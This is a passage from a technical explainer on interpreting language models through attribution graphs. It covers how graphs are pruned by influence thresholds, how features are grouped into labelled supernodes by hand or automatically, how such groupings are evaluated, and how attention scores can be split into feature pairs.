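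Ameisen and colleagues' published pseudocode is slightly stricter. It keeps a node only if the cumulative share, including that node, is at most 80 per cent. Adding e₁ raises the share from 68 to 94 per cent, so this version would drop e₁ too, even though e₁ directly supplies 30 per cent of the output's input. The difference hardly matters in a graph with thousands of nodes, because no single node changes the total by much.

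The pseudocode also exempts no type of node from pruning, so it ranks tokens and errors together with features when choosing which nodes to keep. Followed literally, it would even delete the output node, which has no influence on itself, so a working version has to exempt at least that node.

Ameisen and colleagues say that the threshold corresponds only very roughly to the share of influence on the output that survives pruning. In the example, f₁ and e₂ alone hold 68 per cent of the summed influence. But if only those two nodes remain, the only path left from a token to the output is e₂ → f₁ → y, with a strength of 0.45, so more than half of the path strength is lost.

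### Pruning the edges

Ameisen and colleagues prune the edges in a second step. They rescale the inputs of the remaining nodes and give each edge the score

score(s → t) = Aₜₛ · influence(t)

with the influence of an output node set to its probability. An edge scores highly if it supplies a large part of its target's input and the target matters to the output. They keep the highest-scoring edges that together cover about 98 per cent of the total.

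With f₂ gone from the example, y gets 0.67 of its input from f₁ and 0.33 from e₁. If y has a probability of 1, the edge scores are

- f₁ → y: 0.67
- e₂ → f₁: 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.50
- e₁ → y: 0.33
- e₁ → f₁: 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.17

A threshold of 98 per cent keeps all four. A threshold of 85 per cent would drop the edge from e₁ to f₁ but keep both nodes.

On real prompts, the two steps typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Most of the reduction in edges probably comes from deleting nodes. If edges were spread evenly, removing nine nodes in ten would leave about one edge in a hundred, and the edge threshold would only have to reduce those by a factor of 5. For the 20-token Haiku prompt, these factors would leave about 470 features and 11,000 edges.

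*SCAN* (2026), a method for editing a language model's knowledge, prunes edges first. For each target, it ranks all the nodes with a path to that target by their total influence on it, and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their cumulative share of the influence reaches a threshold. It then deletes any node that no longer feeds another. Because it treats each target separately, a minor feature that survives keeps as large a share of its inputs as an important one. The method of Ameisen and colleagues instead keeps more of its edges for the nodes that matter most to the answer.

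### What a stricter threshold costs

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, at four node thresholds. They counted pruned nodes as errors, so the completeness score (the influence-weighted share of node inputs that comes from features and tokens) falls as nodes are removed. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score | Score lost per 10 nodes removed |
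|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 | 0.016 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.043 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses almost nothing, but pruning it from 55 to 27 loses about ten times as much per node, because only influential nodes are left by then. The default threshold is 0.8, though it doesn't stand out in these numbers. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret.

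The completeness score of 0.70 is calculated from the weights in the graph, so it doesn't mean that the 55 nodes could produce 70 per cent of the behaviour on their own. To measure faithfulness, a researcher would have to ablate everything outside the 55 nodes and see whether the model still completes the acronym.

Readers can try other thresholds on open models with the *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). It runs this algorithm on models with up to 14 billion parameters and lets the user set the share of node and edge influence to keep. By default it starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95 per cent of the probability.

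### Building only the part that matters

Pruning makes a graph easier to read, but building the full graph first can take a lot of compute. Finding all the edges into one node takes a backward pass through the model, and long prompts have many nodes. Hanna and colleagues therefore let users limit how many nodes the library traces back from. The *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is a version of this library with a default limit of 7,500 features, for which A has about 56 million entries. A model with as many active features per token as Claude 3.5 Haiku would reach this limit after 32 tokens.

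For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build the graph greedily, starting from the output:

1. Compute the edges into the output nodes.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far, treating those not yet explored as errors.
3. Compute the edges into the most influential unexplored nodes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graph has a chosen number of explored nodes.

In the small example, the first step finds f₁, f₂ and e₁. Exploring f₁ next reveals e₂. If the budget runs out there, f₂ counts as an error, and the path from e₂ through f₂ is missed. The estimated influence of e₂ is then 0.45 instead of 0.55. Greedy construction can underestimate a node's influence if much of it runs through nodes the search never explored.

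*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces circuits in image generators, which required a greedy search. Its main model, FLUX.1[schnell], turns random noise into a picture in four steps. The model has 1,024 positions for image patches and 512 for words of the prompt, and it processes the two groups in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the value of one feature at one position and one step, rather than an output token. Mazur et al. estimate that a full graph for a late image feature would need about 10,000 backward passes, not counting those needed to trace the sources of its sources.

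The search stops after 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on an H100. The method adds the effects of the features the search didn't reach to separate "truncation error" nodes. Readers can then tell whether a gap in the graph exists because the search stopped too early (a large truncation error) or because the transcoder missed something (a large reconstruction error).

A larger budget helped only a little. On 30 target features, Mazur and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another with the effect of ablating it in the original model, using the Spearman correlation (1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated). Tripling the budget from 500 passes to 1,500 raised the correlation from 0.658 to 0.691 but roughly doubled the average size of the pruned graph, from 317 nodes to 652.

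### Pruned graphs of an image model

Mazur and colleagues pruned graphs for 86 target features, using the same 80 and 98 per cent thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues. Before pruning, they merged nodes for the same feature at different positions and added up their effects. The table gives median sizes.

| Stage | Nodes, image targets | Nodes, text targets | Edges, image targets | Edges, text targets |
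|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the greedy search | 10,356 | 4,092 | 1,442,714 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging positions | 900 | 1,010 | 272,805 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 493 | 16,297 | 61,240 |

Pruning reduced the number of nodes by a factor of only about 2.4 here, far less than the factor of 10 for language models, partly because the greedy search and the merging had already done much of the reduction. Mazur and colleagues also exempt all error nodes from pruning, because without them readers couldn't tell unexplained input from structure that pruning had removed.

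The graphs for text features started with fewer nodes than those for image features but were larger after pruning. In the image stream, a few features hold most of the influence, so a short list reaches 80 per cent. The text stream needs a longer list because its influence is spread more evenly. A percentage threshold therefore doesn't guarantee a readable graph, since the pruned graph will still be large if a model spreads a computation over many features of similar importance.

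A single threshold can also remove a whole part of the mechanism. Text features are concentrated in early layers and image features dominate the later ones, so ranking them together could discard entire regions of one stream that take part in the circuit. Mazur and colleagues avoid this by applying the 80 per cent threshold to each stream separately. Graphs for language models aren't divided into text and image streams, but a single threshold could presumably still remove a group of early features whose effects are spread thinly over many later ones.

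For image targets, error nodes accounted for more of the missing information in these graphs than pruning did. Pruning removed an average of 4.4 per cent of the target's direct input (not counting constant terms), while error nodes supplied 30 per cent. The reverse was true for text targets, where pruning removed 5.8 per cent and errors supplied 3.5 per cent. These figures cover only the last step into the target, so they don't measure what pruning removed further back.

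### How well influence predicts real effects

Pruning assumes that a node with little influence in the graph has little effect in the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. It therefore makes sense to count indirect paths when pruning.

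They also compared the influence of one feature on another with how much ablating the first changed the second's activation, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72. But part of this agreement is almost guaranteed, because they hold attention patterns fixed in their experiments, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, as in the graph. As they point out, only effects that pass through intermediate features really test the graph.

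Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test in which the rest of the model could respond freely. The median correlations were 0.69 for image targets and 0.56 for text targets. Influence identified the strongest effects fairly well, but among pairs with low or medium influence, the real effects of similarly ranked pairs could differ tenfold or more. Pruning thresholds fall in this range, so the order of nodes near the cut-off is unreliable. The test used only the 30 most influential features in each graph, and the ranking may well be worse further down.

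### Inhibition and cancellation

Influence ignores the sign of an effect, so pruning removed f₂ from the small example because it was weak, not because it was inhibitory. If f₂ had contributed −6 instead of −1, it would have had as much direct influence as f₁ and stayed in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero instead of taking their absolute values. f₂ would then have no influence, however strongly it suppressed the output.

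Even a weak inhibitor can change which token the model prefers when the top logits are close. Lowering a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, if the other logit stays the same. A graph without f₂ would show why y was a candidate but not why the model preferred another token.

Ignoring signs can also keep nodes that have no net effect. Suppose a feature adds 5 to the output directly and also activates an inhibitor that subtracts 5. Removing the feature would not change the output, but both paths count at full strength, so the feature ranks as highly influential. Merging positions before pruning can have the opposite effect and remove nodes that matter. A feature that contributes +5 at one position and −5 at another gets a merged edge of zero, although it may be important at both. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that merging can hide such cancellations,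 but they don't think this was the limiting factor in the cases they studied.

### Features that are switched off

No pruning threshold can recover a suppressed feature, because suppressed features never enter the graph. To explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku invents an answer about something it doesn't know, a researcher has to find what suppressed its "can't answer" features, but the graph has no nodes for those features from which to trace back.

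A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand. Its activation is zero, but its input before the threshold still has causes. Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets +3 from features for a question and −4 from features for a familiar name. The total is −1, so the feature is off because the familiar name suppresses it more than the question excites it. Mazur and colleagues decompose this total rather than the activation, so they can trace a graph for an inactive feature as easily as for an active one.

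It is hard to know which feature to add because tens of millions are inactive on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues used contrastive prompts, which are pairs that differ only in the respect under study, such as the prompts about Michael Jordan and the invented Michael Batkin. They looked at the features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. A feature that is active for Batkin but inactive for Jordan is a good candidate for one that the model suppresses when it recognises a name.

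Contrastive prompts are only a partial remedy because someone has to think of the right contrast first. A major attraction of attribution graphs is that researchers can explore them without a hypothesis, but they can't do this for suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search by ablating active features and recording which inactive ones then activate. This would find features that a single ablation can activate, but miss any that two other features suppress independently.

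### Context that nobody draws

After pruning, researchers usually present only part of the remaining graph, and they often leave out context that the model needs. In their diagrams of addition, Ameisen and colleagues omit features that represent "this is a math problem", which they describe as boring but necessary. They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams explain, because the omissions would lower the score for reasons that have little to do with the mechanism of interest.

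The omitted context can matter a lot. Ameisen and colleagues began their addition prompt with "calc:" because their 18-layer model adds much better with this prefix. A diagram with one path for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size doesn't show why the prefix helps.

Pruning itself can also remove context that has too little influence. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has minimal influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing where attention heads attend, and the influence measure doesn't include this effect.

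Contrastive prompts can reveal context if the second prompt lacks it, for example by omitting "calc:". Two different sums would not reveal the arithmetic context, because the features for arithmetic are active in both and drop out of the comparison. A pair chosen to reveal a suppressed feature will usually hide the context that the two prompts share.

The choice of output has a similar effect. Hanna and colleagues' library can trace the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a user could trace the logit for "basketball" minus the logit for "football". Features for basketball raise the first logit and lower the second, so they would stand out. Features that promote sports in general raise both, so their direct effects would largely cancel, even though the model might not name a sport at all without them.

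## Grouping, labelling and displaying feature nodes

A pruned attribution graph with hundreds of nodes is still too large to understand as a single picture, so researchers explore it on screen, label the features they find, and merge those that have the same role. This merging produces the diagrams in published work, which have only a few labelled boxes and arrows.

### Exploring a graph on screen

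Ameisen and colleagues built an interface for exploring their graphs. A researcher can start at the output token, click a node for more information, and follow its edges back to the nodes that feed it. Nodes and paths already visited remain easy to return to. The researcher can also select nodes to form a small subgraph and group nodes within it.

For each feature, the interface displays snippets of text, highlighted to show how active the feature is at each token. Some snippets activate the feature more strongly than any others in a large collection of text, and the rest range from that level of activation down to zero. The interface also lists the output tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses. This list is more informative for features in later layers.

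Ameisen and colleagues released a simplified version of the interface under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code. For open models, researchers can compute and prune graphs with the *circuit-tracer* library and view them on Neuronpedia, a website that also has a page of examples for each feature. People can publish annotated graphs there too. One is for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". Its annotator pinned 21 features and sorted them into five named groups. The full graph is far larger. Birardi and Paulo (2026) computed one for the same prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* and had 1,182 features left after pruning.

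### Labelling a feature

Features in the early and late layers are the easiest to label. Early features often respond to one word or a few closely related words. Late features often promote a particular next token, and Ameisen and colleagues label these "say X". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so the researcher may have to combine evidence from text examples, promoted tokens and neighbouring features in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

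Human labels can be wrong too, as with the mislabelled addition features. Ameisen and colleagues also found it hard to tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in the example texts.

Some ways of checking labels miss such mistakes. Zhang and Wang describe a hypothetical feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens. One common check gives a language model the label and asks it to predict whether the feature is active on randomly chosen text. A sample of 1,000 tokens would contain on average 0.1 tokens that activate this feature, so most samples would contain none. The label "Socrates" would pass, as would nearly any other label for something rare.

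A wrong label matters more on a feature that is often active, because it could affect many diagrams. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang tested, the ten most frequently active features typically accounted for 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input, and for more than 30 per cent in some SAEs.

Ameisen and colleagues report, however, that even imperfect labels reveal a lot of structure. This may be because a path through a graph usually involves many features, and one bad label among several good ones is easy to notice.

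### Supernodes in the acronym graph

A supernode is a group of feature nodes that a researcher treats as one because they play the same role on a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues introduce the idea with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". "DAG" is a single token in the model's vocabulary, so the model has to work out all three letters in one step.

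Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different contexts or with different capitalisation. These differences might matter on another prompt, but here only the word's first letter, D, is relevant. All three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one box.

The other boxes work the same way. Features for "Digital" activate "say D_" features, which promote tokens that begin with D. Features for "Analytics" activate a "say _A" feature, which promotes tokens with A as the second letter. Both contribute to "say DA_", and features for "Group" supply the last letter. These paths meet at "say DAG". Two more boxes represent that the model is writing an acronym and has already written the N.

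An arrow between two supernodes summarises the many edges between their members. Each member of the target receives a total contribution from the members of the source, and the arrow's weight is a weighted average of these totals. For example, if the "Digital" features together contributed 0.3 to one member of "say D_" and 0.5 to the other, and the two members were weighted equally, the arrow's weight would be 0.4.

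To test the diagram, Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its normal activation. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" barely changed the output, partly because that supernode has only one feature, while "say D_" has six. The output did change when they multiplied the "say _A" feature's activation by −5 instead of −1. Boxes in a supernode diagram can therefore look equally important even when they contain very different amounts of the computation.

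Ameisen and colleagues group features differently depending on the claim they want to illustrate. Sometimes they group features that are active in similar contexts, sometimes features that promote similar tokens, and sometimes features with similar edges. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or by their edges, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

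### Why one concept takes several features

Supernodes are needed mainly because a concept often has more than one feature. A larger dictionary often replaces a general feature with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE this became three features, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for encoded text.

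A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't activate on cases that more specific features cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Someone who labelled it "U.S. cities" would wrongly expect to find it in a graph about New York.

CLTs split features too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become less general as the CLT got larger.

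A smaller dictionary would reduce splitting, but it would also leave out information. Leask and colleagues demonstrated this with eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If an inserted feature pointed in much the same direction as an existing one, the reconstruction usually got worse, because the SAE now counted the same information twice. If it was unlike all the existing features, the reconstruction tended to improve, because the smaller SAE had been missing that information.

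Larger SAEs also combine concepts that smaller ones keep apart. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent them with six features, and a blue square activates two of these, "blue" and "square". An SAE with room for nine features can give every combination its own feature, so a blue square activates only one. Training penalises active features, so it favours the larger set even though that set adds no information.

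To see whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It broke many features down into parts that people could interpret. For example, it expressed a feature for Einstein as a sum of parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

They conclude that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their experiments cover SAEs rather than transcoders, but the "during" test suggests that transcoders have at least the splitting problem.

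The right way to group features depends on the prompt. If a prompt's answer depends only on colour, the features for "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" belong in one supernode. If it depends only on shape, "blue square" belongs with "red square" and "green square" instead.

### Automating the groups

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) say in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a researcher needs one to two hours to fully annotate one graph by hand. They use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe the features and group them by description. GPT-5 mini first writes a short description of each feature from five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, the original prompt and the most likely next tokens, and proposes named groups. It assigns the remaining features in batches of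 50, and a final pass merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones.

The instructions contain many judgements about what makes a diagram useful. The language model should leave out features for punctuation and grammar unless they are central to the prompt. It should keep features that represent Texas separate from features that promote the word "Texas". It should merge groups whose differences don't help explain the answer, so neighbouring southern states might share a group while Texas keeps its own.

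A description based on example texts can omit what a feature does over longer distances. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, tested this with MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the input came from further back in the text.

Arora and colleagues therefore group nodes by measured causes and effects. They estimate, for each prompt, how much every input token contributes to a node's activation and how much the node contributes to the logit of each likely next token. These two lists make up the node's attribution profile. Two nodes are similar if both lists are similar. If a is the cosine similarity of their inputs and b that of their effects, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is

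s = 2ab / (a + b)

The score s is the harmonic mean of two nodes' input similarity and their effect similarity, b, so it is low whenever either is low. If the input similarity is 0.9 and the effect similarity is 0.1, an ordinary average would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If the nodes have opposed effects, the method sets b to zero, which makes s zero too. This matters because one neuron may raise the logit of "Austin" while another with the same inputs lowers it, and an experimenter who changed both would see the effects partly cancel. The method averages s over all the prompts on which both nodes appear, then uses a standard clustering algorithm to divide the nodes into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups by hand, and a language model writes the labels.

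Birardi and Paulo instead run the model on extra prompts to see how each feature behaves when the wording changes. For the Dallas prompt, a language model identifies the main concepts and writes four or five probe prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". They then use fixed rules to sort the features into four roles: responding to one word, responding to a family of related words, responding weakly to most of the text, and promoting a word that is about to appear. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode.

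One feature in the Dallas graph shows how the probes help. On the original prompt it was most active at "is", which could have suggested that it detects that word. On the probes it was also active at "the" and "as", and "capital" followed soon after each of these positions. Its strongest activation was at "the" in "the capital city". The rules therefore label it "Say (capital)".

### How good the automatic groups are

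Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human-made ones on 15 annotated graphs for Gemma-2-2B, using two tests with a language model as judge. In the feature test, the judge is given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one feature that belongs to the group. In the text test, the judge is given ten pieces of text and has to pick the five that activate members of the group.

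| Groups made by | Features per group | Feature test (%) | Text test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 66.6 | 81.8 |
| Language model, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| Language model, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| Language model, all features | 26.4 | 93.4 | 83.2 |
| Random assignment | | 22.1 | 54.7 |

The automatic groups look much better than people's groups on the feature test, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the language model sorted the features by their written descriptions, and the test also uses written descriptions to check the groups. The test also takes its wrong options from ungrouped features. When the language model sorts every feature, most of those left over are probably about grammar and punctuation, so they are easy to rule out. On the text test, which is closer to the original evidence, people and the language model do about equally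 well.

Arora and colleagues asked an expert and a language model to describe eight groups that people had already made for a circuit behind the Dallas question. They measured how well a second language model could predict the groups' attribution profiles from each description. For the inputs, the average correlation was 0.78 with the expert's descriptions and 0.77 with the model's. For the effects on the output, it was 0.65 with the expert's and 0.81 with the model's. However, the model wrote 20 descriptions for each group and the researchers kept the one with the highest score, which gave the model a large advantage.

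A question like the Dallas one is a good test because a model can answer it in two steps, from city to state and from state to capital. The state appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a good annotation should reveal it. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 such prompts, half about states and half about countries, and their method produced a group for the intermediate place in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained relevant features that the method failed to group. In the third, the pruned graph contained no relevant features.

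The language model could have guessed the intermediate place, because it saw the prompt and the likely answers. But Patel and colleagues also changed the features in these groups while Gemma-2-2B was running. Setting them to zero made the correct answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, so the groups contained features that Gemma-2-2B used.

Arora and colleagues ran a similar test on their automatic groups. Llama normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin", with a probability of 96.5 per cent. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", it answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 per cent, as if it had completed the first step but not the second. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7 per cent and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 per cent. Most of the other groups made little difference when removed one at a time.

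Birardi and Paulo set a harder test, in which they suppressed the groups for one state, amplified the groups for another, and checked whether the model switched its answer to the second state's capital. With Texas as the second state, this worked for 40 of the other 49 states. When they used the human-made groups for Texas from Neuronpedia instead, it worked for 38. Randomly chosen features from the same layers never worked, and the most influential features in the graph, chosen without regard to their labels, worked at most six times.

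This is good evidence that the labels pick out something real, because influential features alone were not enough. The human annotator's 21 features controlled the answer nearly as well as the 458 features from the Dallas graph that the automatic method had put into eight groups. The larger set does explain more of the graph, with a completeness score of 0.83 compared with 0.70 for the human version.

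The swaps worked 73 per cent of the time across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states. The rate was 78 per cent for questions about who wrote a book, 42 per cent for who founded a company, and 19 per cent for a painter's first name. These are best-case figures, because Birardi and Paulo tried up to seven combinations of groups for each pair, amplified the features by a factor of 20 by default, and searched for a better factor when that failed. The swaps show that the groups contain the right features, but not that the model would behave as the diagram predicts after a small change.

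The clearest advantage of automation is its low cost. Patel and colleagues paid about $0.05 to annotate a graph with 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one with around 585. At the lower price, they could annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences for roughly $50, a job that would take a researcher 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Another language model then rated the annotated graphs, and the researchers looked at the ten most promising.

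The researchers found two of the ten graphs interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The prompt doesn't mention water, but the graph contained several groups of river features. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning to name a river. This hypothesis is unconfirmed, but a person probably wouldn't have chosen that sentence to study. Nobody knows how many interesting graphs the rating missed among the other 990.

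The method did badly on arithmetic. Patel and colleagues checked whether their labels for Gemma-2-2B would show anything like Claude 3.5 Haiku's separate paths for last digits and approximate size. They annotated about 200 addition prompts, which produced 1,885 groups. A language model classified only 12 of the labels as naming a step in the arithmetic. Most of the others named something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign. In the graph for "60+90=", one group had the label "year digits" and another "plus as 'at least'".

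Yet these groups scored 87 per cent on the feature test and 70 per cent on the text test. Features that respond to the digit 4 belong together, so the judge easily recognises them, but knowing this doesn't help explain how the model adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that their scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals the mechanism. This also weakens the comparison with human annotators, since a person might accept a less coherent group to show how a computation works.

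Part of the problem may be that the language model is given only the descriptions, without each feature's layer, position in the prompt or edges, all of which a human annotator can use. In text about prices and dates, a feature that combines a 6 and a 9 may look like any other digit feature. Attribution profiles include some of the missing information, and the probe method could use sums as probes.

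### Supernodes as coarse nodes

A fair objection to supernodes is that they bring back the coarse nodes that features were meant to replace. The analyst also chooses the boundaries of each supernode, whereas a head is a fixed part of the model. Two researchers studying the same graph could draw different supernodes and explain the graph differently, and both explanations might pass a test that changes whole groups at once.

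Arora and colleagues measured how well separated their groups of nodes were and got scores of 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, on a scale from −1 to 1. A score near zero means that many nodes are almost as close to another group as to their own, so many of the boundaries could reasonably have been drawn elsewhere, even though an algorithm drew them. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes were and left readers to judge.

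Circuits of heads involve similar choices, though, such as how Wang and colleagues sorted their heads into seven classes. Supernodes have the advantage that a reader can look inside each one. The "Digital" supernode contains three features, each with its own text examples and edges. A reader who doubts the label can examine these features, move one to another group, or redraw the diagram without the group. Examining a head in this way requires a further decomposition, such as an SAE trained on its output.

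When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the supernode for Michael Jordan includes features for the name "Michael", features for other celebrities, and some polysemantic features. One of the polysemantic features is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues include it because it carries information about Jordan on this prompt. The label "Michael Jordan" is reasonable for this prompt, but it would be a poor description of that feature in general.

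The analyst also groups the features separately for each prompt, whereas a head's boundaries are the same on every prompt. Regrouping helps when the relevant property changes. The three "Digital" features can share a box when only the first letter matters, but a prompt about digital cameras might need them in separate boxes.

A supernode's label leaves out whatever distinguishes its members, and those distinctions may matter. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels such as "harmful request" cover features that do quite different things at different depths of the model. Interventions on whole supernodes can't reveal such differences, because they change all the members together. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so these experiments are better evidence that a group matters than of exactly what it does.

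Supernodes also transfer poorly from one prompt to another. A researcher could draw a "say 'during'" box for each of the twelve prompts, but the boxes would contain different features. If ablating one box changed the output, the researcher would learn little about the others. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to study whether a mechanism generalises. Circuits of heads have a clear advantage here, since a researcher can test the same head on all twelve prompts.

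One remedy is to group nodes across many prompts at once. Arora and colleagues used a single set of 64 groups for all their questions about state capitals, so the same group can appear in the circuits for Dallas and for other cities. But their nodes are neurons, which exist on every prompt, and their questions are all of one kind. Ameisen and colleagues expect that a lasting solution will require dictionaries that contain both general and specific features, so that researchers can choose the level of detail without building the general features by hand.

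## Explaining attention patterns in feature graphs

A feature graph can be small and well labelled and still leave out the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, a strong edge runs directly from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the output. This means attention heads copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why they attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting" or "sad".

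The graph has this gap because it holds attention weights fixed, which removes every effect a feature has on where a head attends. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, say that the missing information makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still freezes attention and notes that its edges ignore the effects of features on attention patterns.

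A diagram with only two heads explains the "Sally" prompt better. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the heads in terms of features. For any feature X, let prev(X) mean that X was present at the previous token, and let say(X) be a feature that makes the model output X. The two heads then work like this:

1. At the first "Sally", a previous-token head attends one token back and turns the "Aunt" feature there into prev(Aunt).
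2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head looks for a token with prev(Aunt) and finds "Sally".
3. The induction head's OV circuit turns the "Sally" feature into say(Sally).

The frozen graph, where attention is fixed, shows only the last step. The prev(Aunt) feature helps produce the answer by attracting attention, so it has little or no influence there, and pruning will probably delete it.

The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for its answer had a direct edge from "B" features on the letter B to the output "B". A model that picked an option at random and copied its letter could produce a similar graph, so the edge doesn't help explain how Haiku determined that 1945 was correct.

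### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

To explain where a head attends, Kamath and colleagues start from its attention score for a query token q and a key token k:

s = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

An SAE can write each residual stream vector as a sum of features. Leaving out the constant offsets and errors for now,

x_q = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ and x_k = Σⱼ gⱼ vⱼ

where fᵢ and gⱼ are the activations of the features at the two tokens. Putting these sums into the score gives

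s = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ)

Each term corresponds to one query-side feature and one key-side feature. The number in brackets measures how strongly the head matches these two features and is the same for every text. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution.

Suppose an "Aunt" feature has an activation of 2 at the query. At the key, prev(Aunt) has an activation of 3 and "Sally" has an activation of 4. If the head's match between "Aunt" and prev(Aunt) is 0.5 and its match between "Aunt" and "Sally" is 0.05, the two terms are 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.4. The score is their sum, 3.4, and most of it comes from prev(Aunt), which is active because "Sally" follows "Aunt".

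The offsets and errors add more terms. The query's offset is the same for every token, so a term that combines it with a key feature measures how much the head tends to attend to that feature regardless of the query.

The sum of all these terms equals the score exactly, but there are many of them. If 100 features are active at each token, one head has 100 × 100 = 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens. A 20-token text has 210 pairs of tokens, since each token can attend to itself and every earlier one. That makes 2.1 million terms per head and about 300 million for a model with 144 heads, such as GPT-2 Small.

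Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and look at only the largest ones, for the heads and tokens that matter to the answer. Adding up all the terms that contain a particular feature reduces 10,000 numbers to 200 but hides which features match each other. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead use larger units. They split the space in which queries and keys are compared into interpretable, low-dimensional parts, such as one for the category of a word, and attribute the attention score to those parts.

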